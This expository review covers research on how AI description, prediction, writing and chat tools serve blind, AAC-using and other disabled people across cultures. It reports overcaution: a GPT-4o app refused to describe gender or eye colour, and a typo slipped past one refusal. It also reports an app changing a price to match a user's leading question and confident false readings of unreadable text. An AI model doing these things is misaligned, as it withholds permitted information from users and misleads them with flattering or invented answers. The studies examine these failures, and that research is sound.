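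GPT-4.1-mini named the recorded culture for 52.1% of the original photographs and for 54.6% to 59.1% of the pictures made from descriptions. For two of the five models, the increase was larger than chance would explain. The descriptions therefore kept the culture, or even made the object more typical of it. But the describing models had received catalogue data along with the photographs, so they may not have recognised the culture by sight.

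Details of the object itself often changed. A figure that readers saw from behind became one in "frontal pose", yellow writing became gold, and naturally patterned stone became an ink painting. GPT-4.1-mini reported recognising a specific object in only 0.49% of the generated pictures, but it did so in just 2.67% of the original photographs, so this measure is too weak to show how much the descriptions lost.

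Descriptions by museum staff are a useful comparison, although the staff wrote them from records. A language model offered an identification of the specific object for 32.6% of these texts and for 8% to 13% of the models' descriptions of the same objects. The identification matched the catalogue for 9.6% of the museum texts, and for 5% to 8% of the models' descriptions across the full set.

GPT-4.1-mini named the right culture for 80% of photographs of East Asian objects but 25% of those from the Americas, although the museums list 99 of the 100 American objects simply as "American". A simple Western bias does not explain this gap. The model tended to identify American work as European. An American object in the Rococo style does look European, and more American training data might not correct the error. Accuracy may depend as much on how distinctive a culture's objects look as on how often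 they appear in the training data.

A tool can also look up names that a model lacks. *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (2026) compared several captioning systems on traditional Indonesian clothing. For dress from Aceh, a CLIP-based system wrote "a person wearing traditional red clothing with gold accessories". The paper's own system had no training data from Aceh, but it retrieved captions from culturally related provinces and produced specific terms such as "Meukutop" and "songket". A term borrowed from a related province may be wrong for the garment in the picture, and a blind user would find that error harder to notice than a vague caption.

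### Blind users outside the West

There is little direct evidence from blind people outside Western countries. Both of Karamolegkou's surveys recruited people from many countries, but they did so through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and report averages across all respondents. They may well have missed people with poor internet access or little English. *AI-Powered Assistive Technologies for Visual Impairment* (2025), a review, notes that many assistive tools work best for English speakers and that many need fast internet and frequent updates. The sets of African and museum pictures can be used to test what a model knows, but blind people took neither set. A study of blind people in Nairobi or Jakarta, using their own phones and languages, could show how often vague or wrong descriptions cause them trouble, and whether language, cultural knowledge or a slow connection is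 the largest obstacle.

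## Undetected errors and descriptions of people in daily use

Tests of image description measure how often a model is wrong, but in daily use the harm also depends on whether the user notices the error. If an app misreads "100 mg" on a medicine packet as "200 mg", a sighted person can see the mistake by looking at the packet, while a blind person may take the wrong dose.

Suppose an app misreads ten labels out of 100. A user who can see the labels might catch nine of the mistakes and act on one, while a user who can judge the answers only by whether they make sense might catch three and act on seven. In this invented example, the app is equally accurate for both people, but the second acts on seven times as many errors.

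### Mistakes that blind and sighted users report

The American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey covered 1,735 American adults who use AI, 1,070 of whom had a disability or health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results, and Hanuschock and Silverman later examined responses from the 622 people who used image descriptions. Among blind and low-vision users, 21% said that a mistake in a description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users.

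This is weak evidence that errors do more harm when the user can't see the picture. About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on descriptions every day, compared with 9% of the sighted users, so they had far more chances to encounter a harmful mistake. Harm per description may be no more common for them. Hanuschock and Silverman also point out that blind people may use the tools for riskier tasks, such as reading financial or medical papers. On the other hand, the survey could understate harm because users can't report mistakes they never discovered.

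The mistakes people reported were often easy to notice. One person photographed a tube of ointment and asked for the directions, and the app answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". A wrong dose of the right medicine would not have raised the same suspicion. Another person caught serious errors in a tax form only by going over it with a human. A blind job applicant who had to take a picture-based test asked ChatGPT what the pictures showed, but its answers kept changing.

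Disabled users were also more likely than nondisabled users to rate image descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but less likely to rate automatic captions that way (50% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues take this to mean that disabled people notice caption errors more easily than description errors. The make-up of the disabled groups using each tool supports this interpretation, though it offers little evidence about deaf people. Most of the disabled people who used descriptions were blind or had low vision, while 473 of the 527 disabled people who used captions could hear, and so could compare the captions with the speech. Blind users may also rate descriptions more generously because they compare them with having none.

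### GPT-4o in the daily lives of 20 people

Someone else has to compare the answers with the photographs to count the errors that users miss. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, did this for 20 blind and low-vision people. They built an app that closely resembled Seeing AI and ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The app gave a one-sentence description of each photograph and then answered questions about it. Over two weeks in late 2024, the participants made 551 diary entries, most of which included ratings of their satisfaction and their trust in the information.

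The descriptions were very accurate. The researchers gave a description 3 points if it contained nothing false, 2 if it had one invented detail and 1 if it had more. The average was 2.9, and 92% of the descriptions scored 3. But this score ignores omissions, and a model has few chances to make a mistake in a single sentence about the most obvious things in a picture.

The participants' questions were harder because the participants chose which details to ask about. The table covers the 549 questions whose photographs contained enough information for an answer.

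| Response | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Refused | 59 | 10.8% |
| Off the subject, or a technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

The app therefore gave false information in response to 22.2% of the questions. When refusals and failures are excluded, 26% of its answers contained something false. The participants asked another 77 questions that could not be answered from their photographs, for instance because of blur, and the researchers did not grade those replies. They noticed that the app gave confident answers about text it could not read, so the overall share of false answers may well have been higher.

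Reading was the most common request and the one the app handled least reliably. Participants asked 156 questions about text and graphics. The app refused 28 of them, and 54 of the 118 answers it gave (46%) contained something false. It gave wrong doses, cooking times and addresses that sounded normal. It did much better on questions about visible features such as colour, where 77% of its responses were correct.

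Trust averaged 3.76 out of 5 and satisfaction 4.13. Only 6% of the rated entries had a trust score below the middle of the scale, and those low scores usually came after the user discovered an error. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app said there was none, but a friend nearby saw the mould. If the participant had been alone, they might have rated the same answer highly. The researchers broke the trust scores down by task and place but not by whether the answers were right, so the study cannot show how much less people trusted wrong answers than correct ones.

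In the same team's earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, trust was lower, at 2.43 on a 4-point scale. The new figure would be about 3.07 on that scale. More trust is reasonable when the tool is better, but it can also lead people to check less. One participant gradually stopped comparing the app's answers with other sources after it had been right many times. A better model therefore does not automatically make its users safer. For example, if a hypothetical app is wrong 30 times in 100 and its user catches half of the errors, 15 go unnoticed. If a better app is wrong 20 times in 100 but its user, now less wary, catches only four of the errors, 16 go unnoticed.

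The participants knew that researchers would see their photographs and had been instructed not to base critical decisions on the app alone. They may take more risks with a commercial app in daily life. The model is also more than two years old, so its error rates may not hold for current apps.

### How users check an answer

In *Say It My Way*, a study led from the University of Maryland, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 conversations between 11 blind people and Be My AI, 55 in the laboratory and 363 during ten days of ordinary use. The study was mainly about how people steer the app towards what they need, but the participants also explained when they believed what it told them and how they checked it.

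How they checked an answer depended on the question. If the app said where an object or a door was, they walked over and checked with a hand or a cane. One woman asked about colours several times, especially blacks, greys and navy blues, and believed the answer if it stayed the same. Others asked a second app the same question. For medicines, they preferred to ask a sighted person. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) had also found in *Misfitting With AI* that blind people used their other senses and sighted help to deal with AI errors.

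Participants checked printed text the least. Those in Maryland generally believed what the app read out if it matched their expectations, although they wanted a second opinion on medicine labels and medical reports. In the other diary study, GPT-4o gave more false answers about text than about anything else, and people cannot check ordinary print by touch. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs because they could not easily check them.

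Users noticed some errors because they already knew roughly what the answer should be. Be My AI gave the expiry date of a bag of salad as February 2024, which its owner knew was far too old. For another user, it gave the price of a dog bed in a supermarket as $699.90. When he asked whether the price was really $69.99, the app changed its answer to match. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether it had processed the picture again or only repeated the price he suggested. A question that contains the expected answer is therefore a poor check, and "What is the price?" would have been better.

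Even a neutral question asked twice helps only if the model's mistakes vary. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $r$ the chance that a wrong answer comes back unchanged and $c$ the chance that a right one does. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{same answer twice}) = \frac{e\,r}{e\,r + (1-e)\,c}$$

Asking an app the same question again does little to catch errors if the app usually repeats its mistakes. Suppose an app is wrong 20% of the time and repeats its right answers 95% of the time. If it repeats a tenth of its mistakes, an answer that the user hears twice is wrong about 3% of the time. If it repeats nine-tenths of them, the figure is about 19%. A model is likely to repeat a mistake when glare hides a digit or when it has learned the wrong name for an object. Two apps that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes.

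A new photograph can remove the glare. In the Maryland diaries, taking more pictures solved 66% of the cases where the information was missing or unreadable, but it was often hard work, particularly with bottles and cans. When users asked how to improve a picture, the app gave general advice such as holding the camera steady, although the usual problem was an object out of focus or partly outside the frame. Long replies also take longer to check. In the diaries, the typical conversation contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app.

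Asking a sighted person is probably the best way to check printed text, but it means giving up some privacy. People are often least willing to show anyone the papers where a mistake would do the most damage, such as prescriptions and bank statements. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of the people who used image descriptions would rather have an AI tool than a human read sensitive information, provided the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users preferred the AI if it shared the images with a technology company.

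Tools can do some of the checking themselves. UMIACS, the University of Maryland's institute for computing research, describes a student prototype called VerifAI that tests answers in the background and prompts the user for a clearer photograph when an answer might be wrong. This should work best when the photograph is poor. Misidentified objects in sharp photographs would be harder to catch, unless the background check relies on different training data.

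The Maryland study cannot be used to determine how often Be My AI was wrong, because the participants chose which conversations to submit and judged for themselves whether each had succeeded. They counted 83% of the conversations with a short follow-up as successes, a figure that would include any with errors they did not notice. Some participants may also have given favorable ratings out of politeness. In the laboratory, one woman told the app that its answer was "helpful" although she had not found the door with it.

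### Which users the studies compare

None of this research gives error rates by the user's race. Hanuschock and Silverman compare blind with sighted users but do not break down the reported harm by race or age. The larger report found that men used image descriptions more than women did (44% against 36%), and that age made no clear difference. Some attitudes differed by race. For technical support that involved no private information, 60% of White respondents preferred a human to a chatbot, compared with 52% of other respondents.

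The survey was too small for finer comparisons, such as between Black, Asian and Latino users. About 79% of its respondents were White, and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree. If the 290 blind and low-vision users of image descriptions had the same racial mix, about 60 of them were not White, and about 12 of those 60 would have reported harm at the overall rate.

The two diary studies were smaller still, and their participant tables list age, gender and eyesight but not race. Of the 20 people in the GPT-4o study, 18 lived in the United States, and all had used such apps before. Beginners may trust an app more. One woman in the Maryland study, who was new to this kind of tool, said she had no problem trusting it because of the results she was seeing.

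The studies also do not trace errors to training data. A misread dose could come from a blurred photograph, from an image encoder that loses small print, or from a language model that fills in a more common dose. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback rewards plausible answers over admissions of doubt, but they did not test this. Researchers could learn more by giving the same photographs to models with different training. The Maryland team has released 408 of its conversations, which researchers could also use to check whether newer models make the same mistakes.

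### What blind people want to know about others

A better photograph would settle what dose is printed on a packet, but it would not always settle a person's race or gender, or whether they are blind. Viewers infer these traits from visible details such as brown skin, a beard or a white cane. A tool can state them, guess them from clothes and setting, or decline to identify them. When it guesses, the training data may influence the guess, since web images show more men than women and far more White people than members of any other group.

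For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who are also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the interviewees thought it more appropriate to describe people by concrete visual details than by identity categories, except in pictures where someone's race, gender or disability is central to the meaning. By this standard, "a person with dark brown skin and short grey hair" is usually better than a racial label, but an image description for a post celebrating a city's first Black mayor needs the word "Black".

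Other studies that Hanley and colleagues review found more demand for these categories. On social networks, blind users wanted to know people's gender, race and physical appearance. In public places, they wanted to recognise people they knew and learn about the appearance and demographics of those around them. The findings may differ because Bennett and colleagues chose people who were likely to have been described wrongly, and who could speak both as people who listen to image descriptions and as people who appear in the pictures.

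The 2026 studies add only a few individual views, mostly in favour of more information. A participant in the GPT-4o study had learned that the app would not determine emotion, gender or eye colour, and wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". Another wanted as much information as possible but disliked phrases such as "warm setting", because she did not think an app should tell her how to feel. A lawyer in the Maryland study said that Be My AI had once left things out as "inappropriate", and he wanted a neutral account of everything visible.

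### How products have treated gender, race and faces

Companies made these choices long before they had models that could write a full description. Hanley and colleagues reconstructed the rules behind Facebook's automatic alt text, which began in 2016, from the company's research paper and public statements. Annotators identified the prominent things in a large sample of photographs. Facebook took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103, including every word for gender and vague terms such as "young". The remaining 97 included "beard" and "jewelry", from which many listeners would infer a gender anyway.

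The system mentioned a concept only if it was about 80% confident, or as much as 98% for a few sensitive concepts. A Facebook representative said that race might appear if the confidence was high enough. Such a threshold limits wrong labels, but it can also lead the system to name some groups less often than others. Suppose the system reaches 98% confidence for 60 of 100 pictures of one group and for 30 of 100 pictures of another. It will name the second group half as often, even if every label it gives is right.

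The cautious descriptions could be nearly useless. When an artist ran famous photographs through the system, it described the one of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car". This was mostly a technical limit, because the system could only list tags.

Other companies set different limits. In 2020 Google changed its image-labelling service to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman", arguing that nobody can infer gender from appearance. In April 2021 Amazon's service still predicted "male" or "female" from faces, and Microsoft's captions seemed to include gender only some of the time. Recognising a particular person also raises a question of privacy. Facebook at first left face recognition out of its descriptions, although blind people in its research had asked for it. By early 2021 it offered the feature to users who opted in.

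These rules applied to older systems that their makers could control word by word. An app built on a general model also inherits the refusals that model learned in post-training. The GPT-4o study shows this fairly directly, because the researchers gave the model no instructions about people or sensitive subjects. The model repeatedly refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour. But it told two others about their own appearance, and when one of them asked whether a photograph showed two men, it confirmed that it did. Another participant accidentally got past a refusal when a typing error turned his question into "Discord a man there".

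The refusals did not match the distinction that Bennett and colleagues' interviewees made. Eye colour is a concrete visual detail, yet the model refused to give it to one user while stating the gender of strangers for another. The app was also inconsistent with letters, reading one participant a full letter about his salary but refusing to read another person's envelope. This makes refusals hard for blind users to predict and plan around.

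Be My AI can describe people in at least some cases. One woman in the Maryland study sent it a group photograph, told it she was the one in the striped dress holding a white cane, and discussed her outfit with it, including her earrings. A handful of conversations is not enough to determine an app's general rules, and companies can change those rules without announcing it.

Researchers have measured errors by group in models and older recognition systems, but there are no comparable figures for assistive apps. Hanley and colleagues cite research in which computer vision disproportionately misidentified people of colour and non-binary people, or failed to identify them at all. In OpenAI's own test from the same period, CLIP assigned non-human labels most often to Black people. The GPT-4o diaries cannot provide figures for apps, because describing people was the stated goal of less than 1%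 of use. The diary researchers also judged answers by looking at the photographs. If a researcher agrees with the app's description of "two men", that shows only that the description matches the researcher's impression, not how the people identify. Measuring real errors would require pictures of people who had said how they identify.

### Whether a tool should say

The main argument for describing people is equal access. Sighted people can see a stranger's apparent age, gender and skin colour at a glance, and use them to follow a conversation or find someone in a crowd. A blind person whose app leaves out these details has to ask somebody or do without. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that refusals create artificial barriers to information that people may struggle to get privately any other way. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that tools not censor descriptions without the user's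 consent. This argument is especially strong when the user is the person in the picture.

Leaving out a person's gender or race can also reinforce bias. A listener who hears only "a doctor" may imagine a man. If an app mentions race only for people who aren't White, its users will learn to assume that everyone else is White.

One argument for withholding descriptions is that the people in the picture have not agreed to let a machine classify them. Facebook said it held back details that blind users had asked for because the tags might be wrong or offensive. A blind listener can't see that a label is doubtful and may repeat it to the person's face. Google objected that appearance does not reveal gender, and if so, a more accurate model will not solve the problem. These are good reasons for caution about identity labels, but not for refusing to give eye colour or hairstyle, which anyone looking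 at the picture could confirm.

Guesses based on stereotypes cause a further problem because their errors all go in the same direction. If an app calls doctors men and nurses women whenever it is unsure, a blind listener never learns that some of those doctors are women and some of those nurses are men.

Describing visible details avoids much of this, and Bennett and colleagues' interviewees generally preferred it. The tool must still choose which details to mention, and a beard or a headscarf can suggest an identity as strongly as a label does. The exception for pictures in which identity is central is harder to automate, because the photograph alone may not show that the woman at the lectern is her city's first Black mayor. A caption or her own words would show this, if the tool has access to them. When a user asks directly, "appears to be a woman" answers the question while making the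 uncertainty clear. But if an app uses "appears to be" for every person, the listener can't tell which guesses are less reliable.

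## Word prediction, writing help, chat and speech recognition

An AAC device speaks for its user, and listeners take what it says as the user's own words. Language models now help choose those words. They also suggest phrases to people who are writing, answer disabled people's questions and turn speech into text. A gap in the training data causes a different kind of harm in each of these uses.

### Saving keystrokes on an AAC device

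People who type with an eye tracker or a single switch write very slowly. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, put the average for AAC users at about five words a minute. Prediction helps by offering whole words to pick, and the usual measure of the help is

$$\text{keystroke savings} = \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) \times 100\%$$

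Here $n$ is the number of key presses needed to type a text letter by letter, and $m$ is the number needed when the user picks from the predictions.

Suppose a keyboard suggests five words at a time, and one keystroke inserts a word and the space after it. The user wants to ask either "can we have pizza" or "can we have injera", a flatbread eaten in Ethiopia and Eritrea. The figures in this example are invented.

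| Word | Keystrokes without prediction | Keystrokes with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| can | 4 | 2 |
| we | 3 | 1 |
| have | 5 | 1 |
| pizza | 6 | 2 |
| injera | 7 | 7 |

Asking for pizza takes 6 keystrokes instead of 18, or 67% fewer. Asking for injera takes 11 instead of 19, or 42% fewer, and that whole reduction comes from the three words the sentences share. With an eye tracker that needs one second per letter, asking for injera takes five seconds longer than asking for pizza every time, unless the device learns from what its user types.

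Large language models predict tokens, but many AAC devices need to predict the next letter. Someone who has typed "yeste" almost certainly wants an "r". But a model's training data rarely contains the word cut off at that point, and when Gaines and Vertanen used the model's next-token prediction directly, "r" got a probability of 0.0047. Their method removes the unfinished word, has the model generate it again, keeps only the versions that begin with "yeste" and adds up the probabilities for each next letter, which raises the probability of "r" to 0.9999.

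They also adapted a small model, Meta's OPT-350M, by training it further on everyday dialogues and text messages. Text from AAC users is hard to obtain, partly for privacy reasons, so most of the test sentences came from crowd workers who invented things they might say or write. The table gives keystroke savings for a simulated user who never makes a typing error and picks the right word as soon as it appears. The older model in the first column uses counts of letter sequences.

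| Test text | Older model | OPT-350M | OPT-350M, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented written messages | 59.7% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| Invented spoken remarks | 60.0% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Phrases saved by people with ALS, who may lose their speech | 62.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| Talks written by one AAC user | 55.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Average of all five tests | 59.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

At one second per keystroke, the average spoken remark would take 40 seconds to type without predictions, 16.0 with the older model and 13.1 with the adapted one. Real users would gain less because reading the suggestions takes time, and earlier research found that predictions can slow people down.

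The adaptation did not help with the talks. Their sentences were two to three times as long as the invented ones and dealt with the speaker's life with ALS, while the added training text was small talk. One person's talks can't show how common this is. But a developer who assumes that AAC users mostly make small talk will build a device that helps them least when they have something complicated to say.

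Using a larger model did not help either. Llama 3.1 8B, with about 24 times as many parameters and far more training text, predicted the next letter no better than the unadapted OPT-350M. Gaines and Vertanen suspect that performance depends on the amount of well-matched English. They tried to find more of it by selecting conversational sentences from C4, the corpus whose blocklist had removed so much African American English, but their best model did not use those sentences. They expect much larger gains from adapting a model to each user's own writing, if that can be done privately.

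A missing word slows some users down, but others cannot say it at all. Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024), in *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, interviewed 12 autistic adults in the United States. They distinguish typing apps from symbol apps, in which the user presses buttons that somebody has programmed in advance. If a word has no button, the user cannot say it until someone adds one. All 12 participants wanted to be able to type at least occasionally, some of them for this reason. All were native English speakers, and Martin and Nagalakshmi note that very little research deals with AAC in other languages.

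### Accent and identity in AAC voices

Listeners also judge an AAC user by the device's voice. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, surveyed AAC users in eight countries about their devices' voices. They kept only 53 of 692 responses because many of the rest seemed to come from bots or from people with no connection to AAC. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, respondents born in the United States averaged 3.58 and those born elsewhere 2.70. Non-binary respondents averaged 2.62, compared with 3.56 for men and women. Only ten respondents were born abroad and eight were non-binary, so the size of these gaps is very uncertain. In their comments, Spanish speakers wrote that there was no Mexican or no Argentine voice, and an Irish speaker described having to respell words so that an English voice would pronounce them.

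A device has no Argentine voice because no company made or licensed one for it, so gaps like this have little to do with web data. Voice generators differ in that they produce a voice from a written description. Weinberg and colleagues tried one, ElevenLabs, with six AAC users. A Black American man heard a voice that reminded him of his late stepfather. "For 31 years, I never heard a voice synthesizer sound like me," he said. The tool worked less well for others. One Argentine's new voice kept shifting into a neutral accent mid-sentence. A non-binary participant asked for American English with Mandarin words mixed in, and got voices that skipped the Chinese or gave the English a Chinese accent. The same participant never got the gender-neutral voice they asked for.

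Weinberg and colleagues attribute such failures to limited training data. This is plausible, but they did not examine the data behind ElevenLabs. The right accent is also not always enough to make a voice suit its user. Another Argentine had spoken for years through a Mexican voice called Rodrigo, and when he sent friends clips of Argentine voices, they replied that it wasn't him. Weinberg, who uses AAC and is also Argentine, finally had a generated voice that sounded right, but its accent began to shift after ElevenLabs updated its model.

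### Writing suggestions for Indian and American writers

Suggested phrases can change what people write as well as how fast they write it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write three short texts in English, about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key or ignore by continuing to type.

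| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text, unaided | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per text, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text from GPT-4o | 53% | 42% |

Indian writers saved slightly more time than Americans with GPT-4o's suggestions, but the difference was not significant. The paper's summary reports that Americans gained more, based on their higher speed *per accepted suggestion*. That measure divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted, so two people who both write 30 words a minute would score 10 and 5 if one accepted three suggestions and the other six. The figures show that the Indian writers let GPT-4o write more of their text for a similar time saving.

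The evidence on style is better. Agarwal and colleagues turned each text into a vector and compared Indian with American texts by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did. Some of that rise is unavoidable when one model writes half of everyone's essay, and texts within each country also grew more alike. The researchers therefore also compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing about twice as far as they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing, though both shifts were small.

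A simple classifier correctly told Indian from American emails 83% of the time without GPT-4o's suggestions and 60% of the time with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions had removed most of the differences the classifier relied on. Better grammar does not seem to explain this, since errors fell about equally in both groups.

GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. Most writers ignored these suggestions. Three of the 36 Indian writers who were given suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 who weren't, but this difference could easily be chance. The suggestions changed the details of essays more subtly. Essays on Diwali written without suggestions described the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those written with them tended to describe family gatherings,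 happiness and warmth.

Agarwal and colleagues did not recruit disabled people, who may feel the pull of suggested words more strongly. A fast typist can ignore the suggestion "pizza" without losing time, but someone who writes five words a minute is slowed by every letter of the alternative. Martin and Nagalakshmi report that AAC users in earlier research were keen on language models but feared losing control over what they say. Language models have also linked African American English with negative traits, which is a further difficulty for people who write in it.

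### How people write about disability

Chat and writing tools also reflect how their training text describes disabled people. Early research on this tested models that developers have long since replaced, but it also examined the text. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) tested sentences on Perspective, a tool that scores the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 1. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a blind person" 0.39 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

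Those sentences are extreme cases. When the researchers replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 real Reddit sentences with a recommended phrase for a disabled person, the score rose by only 0.007 on average. Phrases that disability organisations advise against raised it by 0.057.

The team then looked at 405,000 online comments that people had labelled for mentions of disability. Mental illness came up in 4,889 of them and every other kind of disability in fewer than 100, so most groups were nearly absent. The portrayal of mental illness was also skewed. People had marked 21% of the comments that mentioned it as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Even after the researchers balanced toxic and harmless comments, "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" appeared unusually often around mental illness, and "homeless" was more strongly associated with it than "treatment" was.

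Hutchinson and colleagues also tested BERT, which tended to complete sentences about disabled people with more negative words. But BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so online comments can't directly explain that result.

Developers used BERT in reading aids that replace hard words with easier ones, which led Herold, Waller and Kushalnagar (2022), in *Applying the Stereotype Content Model to assess disability bias*, to ask how it represented deaf and blind people. They gave it sentences such as "A ___ person is capable" and measured

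$$a = \ln \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{trait shown})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{trait hidden})}$$

Suppose BERT gives "deaf" a probability of 0.2% when the trait is hidden and 0.1% when the trait is shown as "capable". Then $a$ is ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. If the probability of "hearing" stays at 0.2%, its $a$ is 0, and the difference of 0.69 is the bias against "deaf" for that trait. Across 1,256 adjectives, the bias was largest for good qualities. BERT linked "disabled", "deaf" and "blind" less strongly with being warm or competent than it linked their opposites.

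Vocabulary may explain part of this. Few people outside the deaf community write "a hearing person", and BERT also favoured the non-disabled word for several bad qualities. Herold and colleagues did not test a reading aid, so it is unclear whether any deaf reader encountered the bias.

### The same question with and without a disability

More recent studies look at whole answers. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tests whether an answer gets worse when the question mentions a disability. The study used 234 questions written by GPT-4o, such as "How do I plan for an emergency fund?", and nine versions of each, with phrases such as "as a person with speech impairments". Twenty-one models answered all of these questions, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, marked each answer out of ten for accuracy, relevance and completeness.

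Depending on the model, between 23% and 57% of the answers about disability scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the plain question, including 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. These figures overstate the problem because the measure counts only the answers that got worse. If 45 answers in 100 fell, 45 rose by as much and 10 stayed the same, the result would be 45% even though the average had not changed. The study's figures for negative tone and unfavourable portrayal are mostly between 50% and 60%, which is close to what random variation could produce.

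Average quality scores fell in all 21 models, by more than chance would explain. A question about saving money with a speech impairment may be harder to answer well, but difficulty doesn't explain some of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B recommended screen readers, which read text aloud, to people with hearing impairments, and the study also found a model suggesting captions and sign-language interpreters to someone who could not see. Web pages on accessibility often list these aids together, so a model could easily make this mistake if it learned the list without learning which aid suits which disability.

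If that is the cause, telling the model which aids people with each disability need should help. Panda and colleagues added such a list to the instructions of two small models. According to their table, scores rose in nine of 12 comparisons for speech impairments, in five for hearing and in only one for vision, where they were already high. No score changed by more than two-thirds of a point.

In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) tested which of nine disability groups models mention when a question doesn't name a disability. They asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible, and counted the groups mentioned in each answer. GPT-4.1 did best, mentioning 64% of the groups per answer on average, while the weakest model mentioned 44%.

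| Disability | AccessEval: answers that scored lower, all models | *Who Gets Left Behind?*: GPT-4.1 answers that mention the group |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 37% | 91% |
| Mobility | 42% | 89% |
| Hearing | 42% | 80% |
| Learning | 37% | 69% |
| Neurological | 43% | 66% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 36% | 63% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 37% | 51% |
| Genetic and developmental | 41% | 40% |
| Speech | 48% | 26% |

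The speech category ranks last in both columns, so chatbots serve many AAC users worst. Otherwise the two columns order the categories very differently. For example, models rarely mention genetic and developmental conditions, but their answers about them were not especially poor.

An answer can be good without naming all nine groups, and Dash and colleagues cut every answer off at 512 tokens, which leaves little room. Still, when they explicitly told four models to cover all nine groups where relevant, the share rose by only three to five percentage points.

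### Disabled people's own judgements

Both of those studies used a language model to do the marking. For *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Dev and colleagues (2023) instead had 56 disabled people try out a chatbot in 19 focus groups. Participants complained less about open insults than about replies that kept returning to physical disability, portrayed disabled people as lonely, sad and hoping for a cure, or praised them as an inspiration.

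*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) turned judgements of this kind into a test. More than 100 disabled people helped to identify the harms, and four disabled reviewers then judged 525 answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. About half of the prompts were written to provoke a bad answer. The rest were ordinary questions, and 13.9% of those got a harmful answer. One model told a blind person to check whether an egg was done by touching the hot pan. Another was asked by someone afraid to leave the house for a list of everything that could go wrong, and gave it in full.

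The team wrote each question with a particular harm in mind, so everyday use should produce fewer bad answers than one in seven. The reviewers also disagreed about 27% of the answers. They agreed on whether an answer was pitying hardly more than chance would predict, but they agreed much more on whether it was physically dangerous.

Prompts about blindness and low vision had the highest rate of harm, 37%, compared with 18% for learning disabilities and neurodiversity. Models mention vision disabilities more than any others, but plenty of text about blind people evidently doesn't teach a model how a blind person does a task such as cooking an egg.

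Disabled people also benefit a lot from these tools. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites interviews in which autistic workers called a language model "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. Opinions differ on whether AI can explain prejudice. According to *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), language models' explanations of why a remark was ableist lacked nuance and came across as judgmental. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) compared GPT-4o's notes with those of trained disabled people. Disabled participants agreed with both equally often. They preferred GPT-4o's notes for their clear style but found more feeling and cultural knowledge in the human ones.

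### Word error rate, and whose speech raises it

Speech recognition is easier to score, because there is a right answer. Word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of added words and $N$ the number of words spoken. If someone says "please cancel my ten thirty appointment on Monday" and the transcript reads "please handle my thirty appointment on the Monday", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra. The rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The formula treats all three errors alike, though the added "the" is harmless and the other two could lead to a missed appointment.

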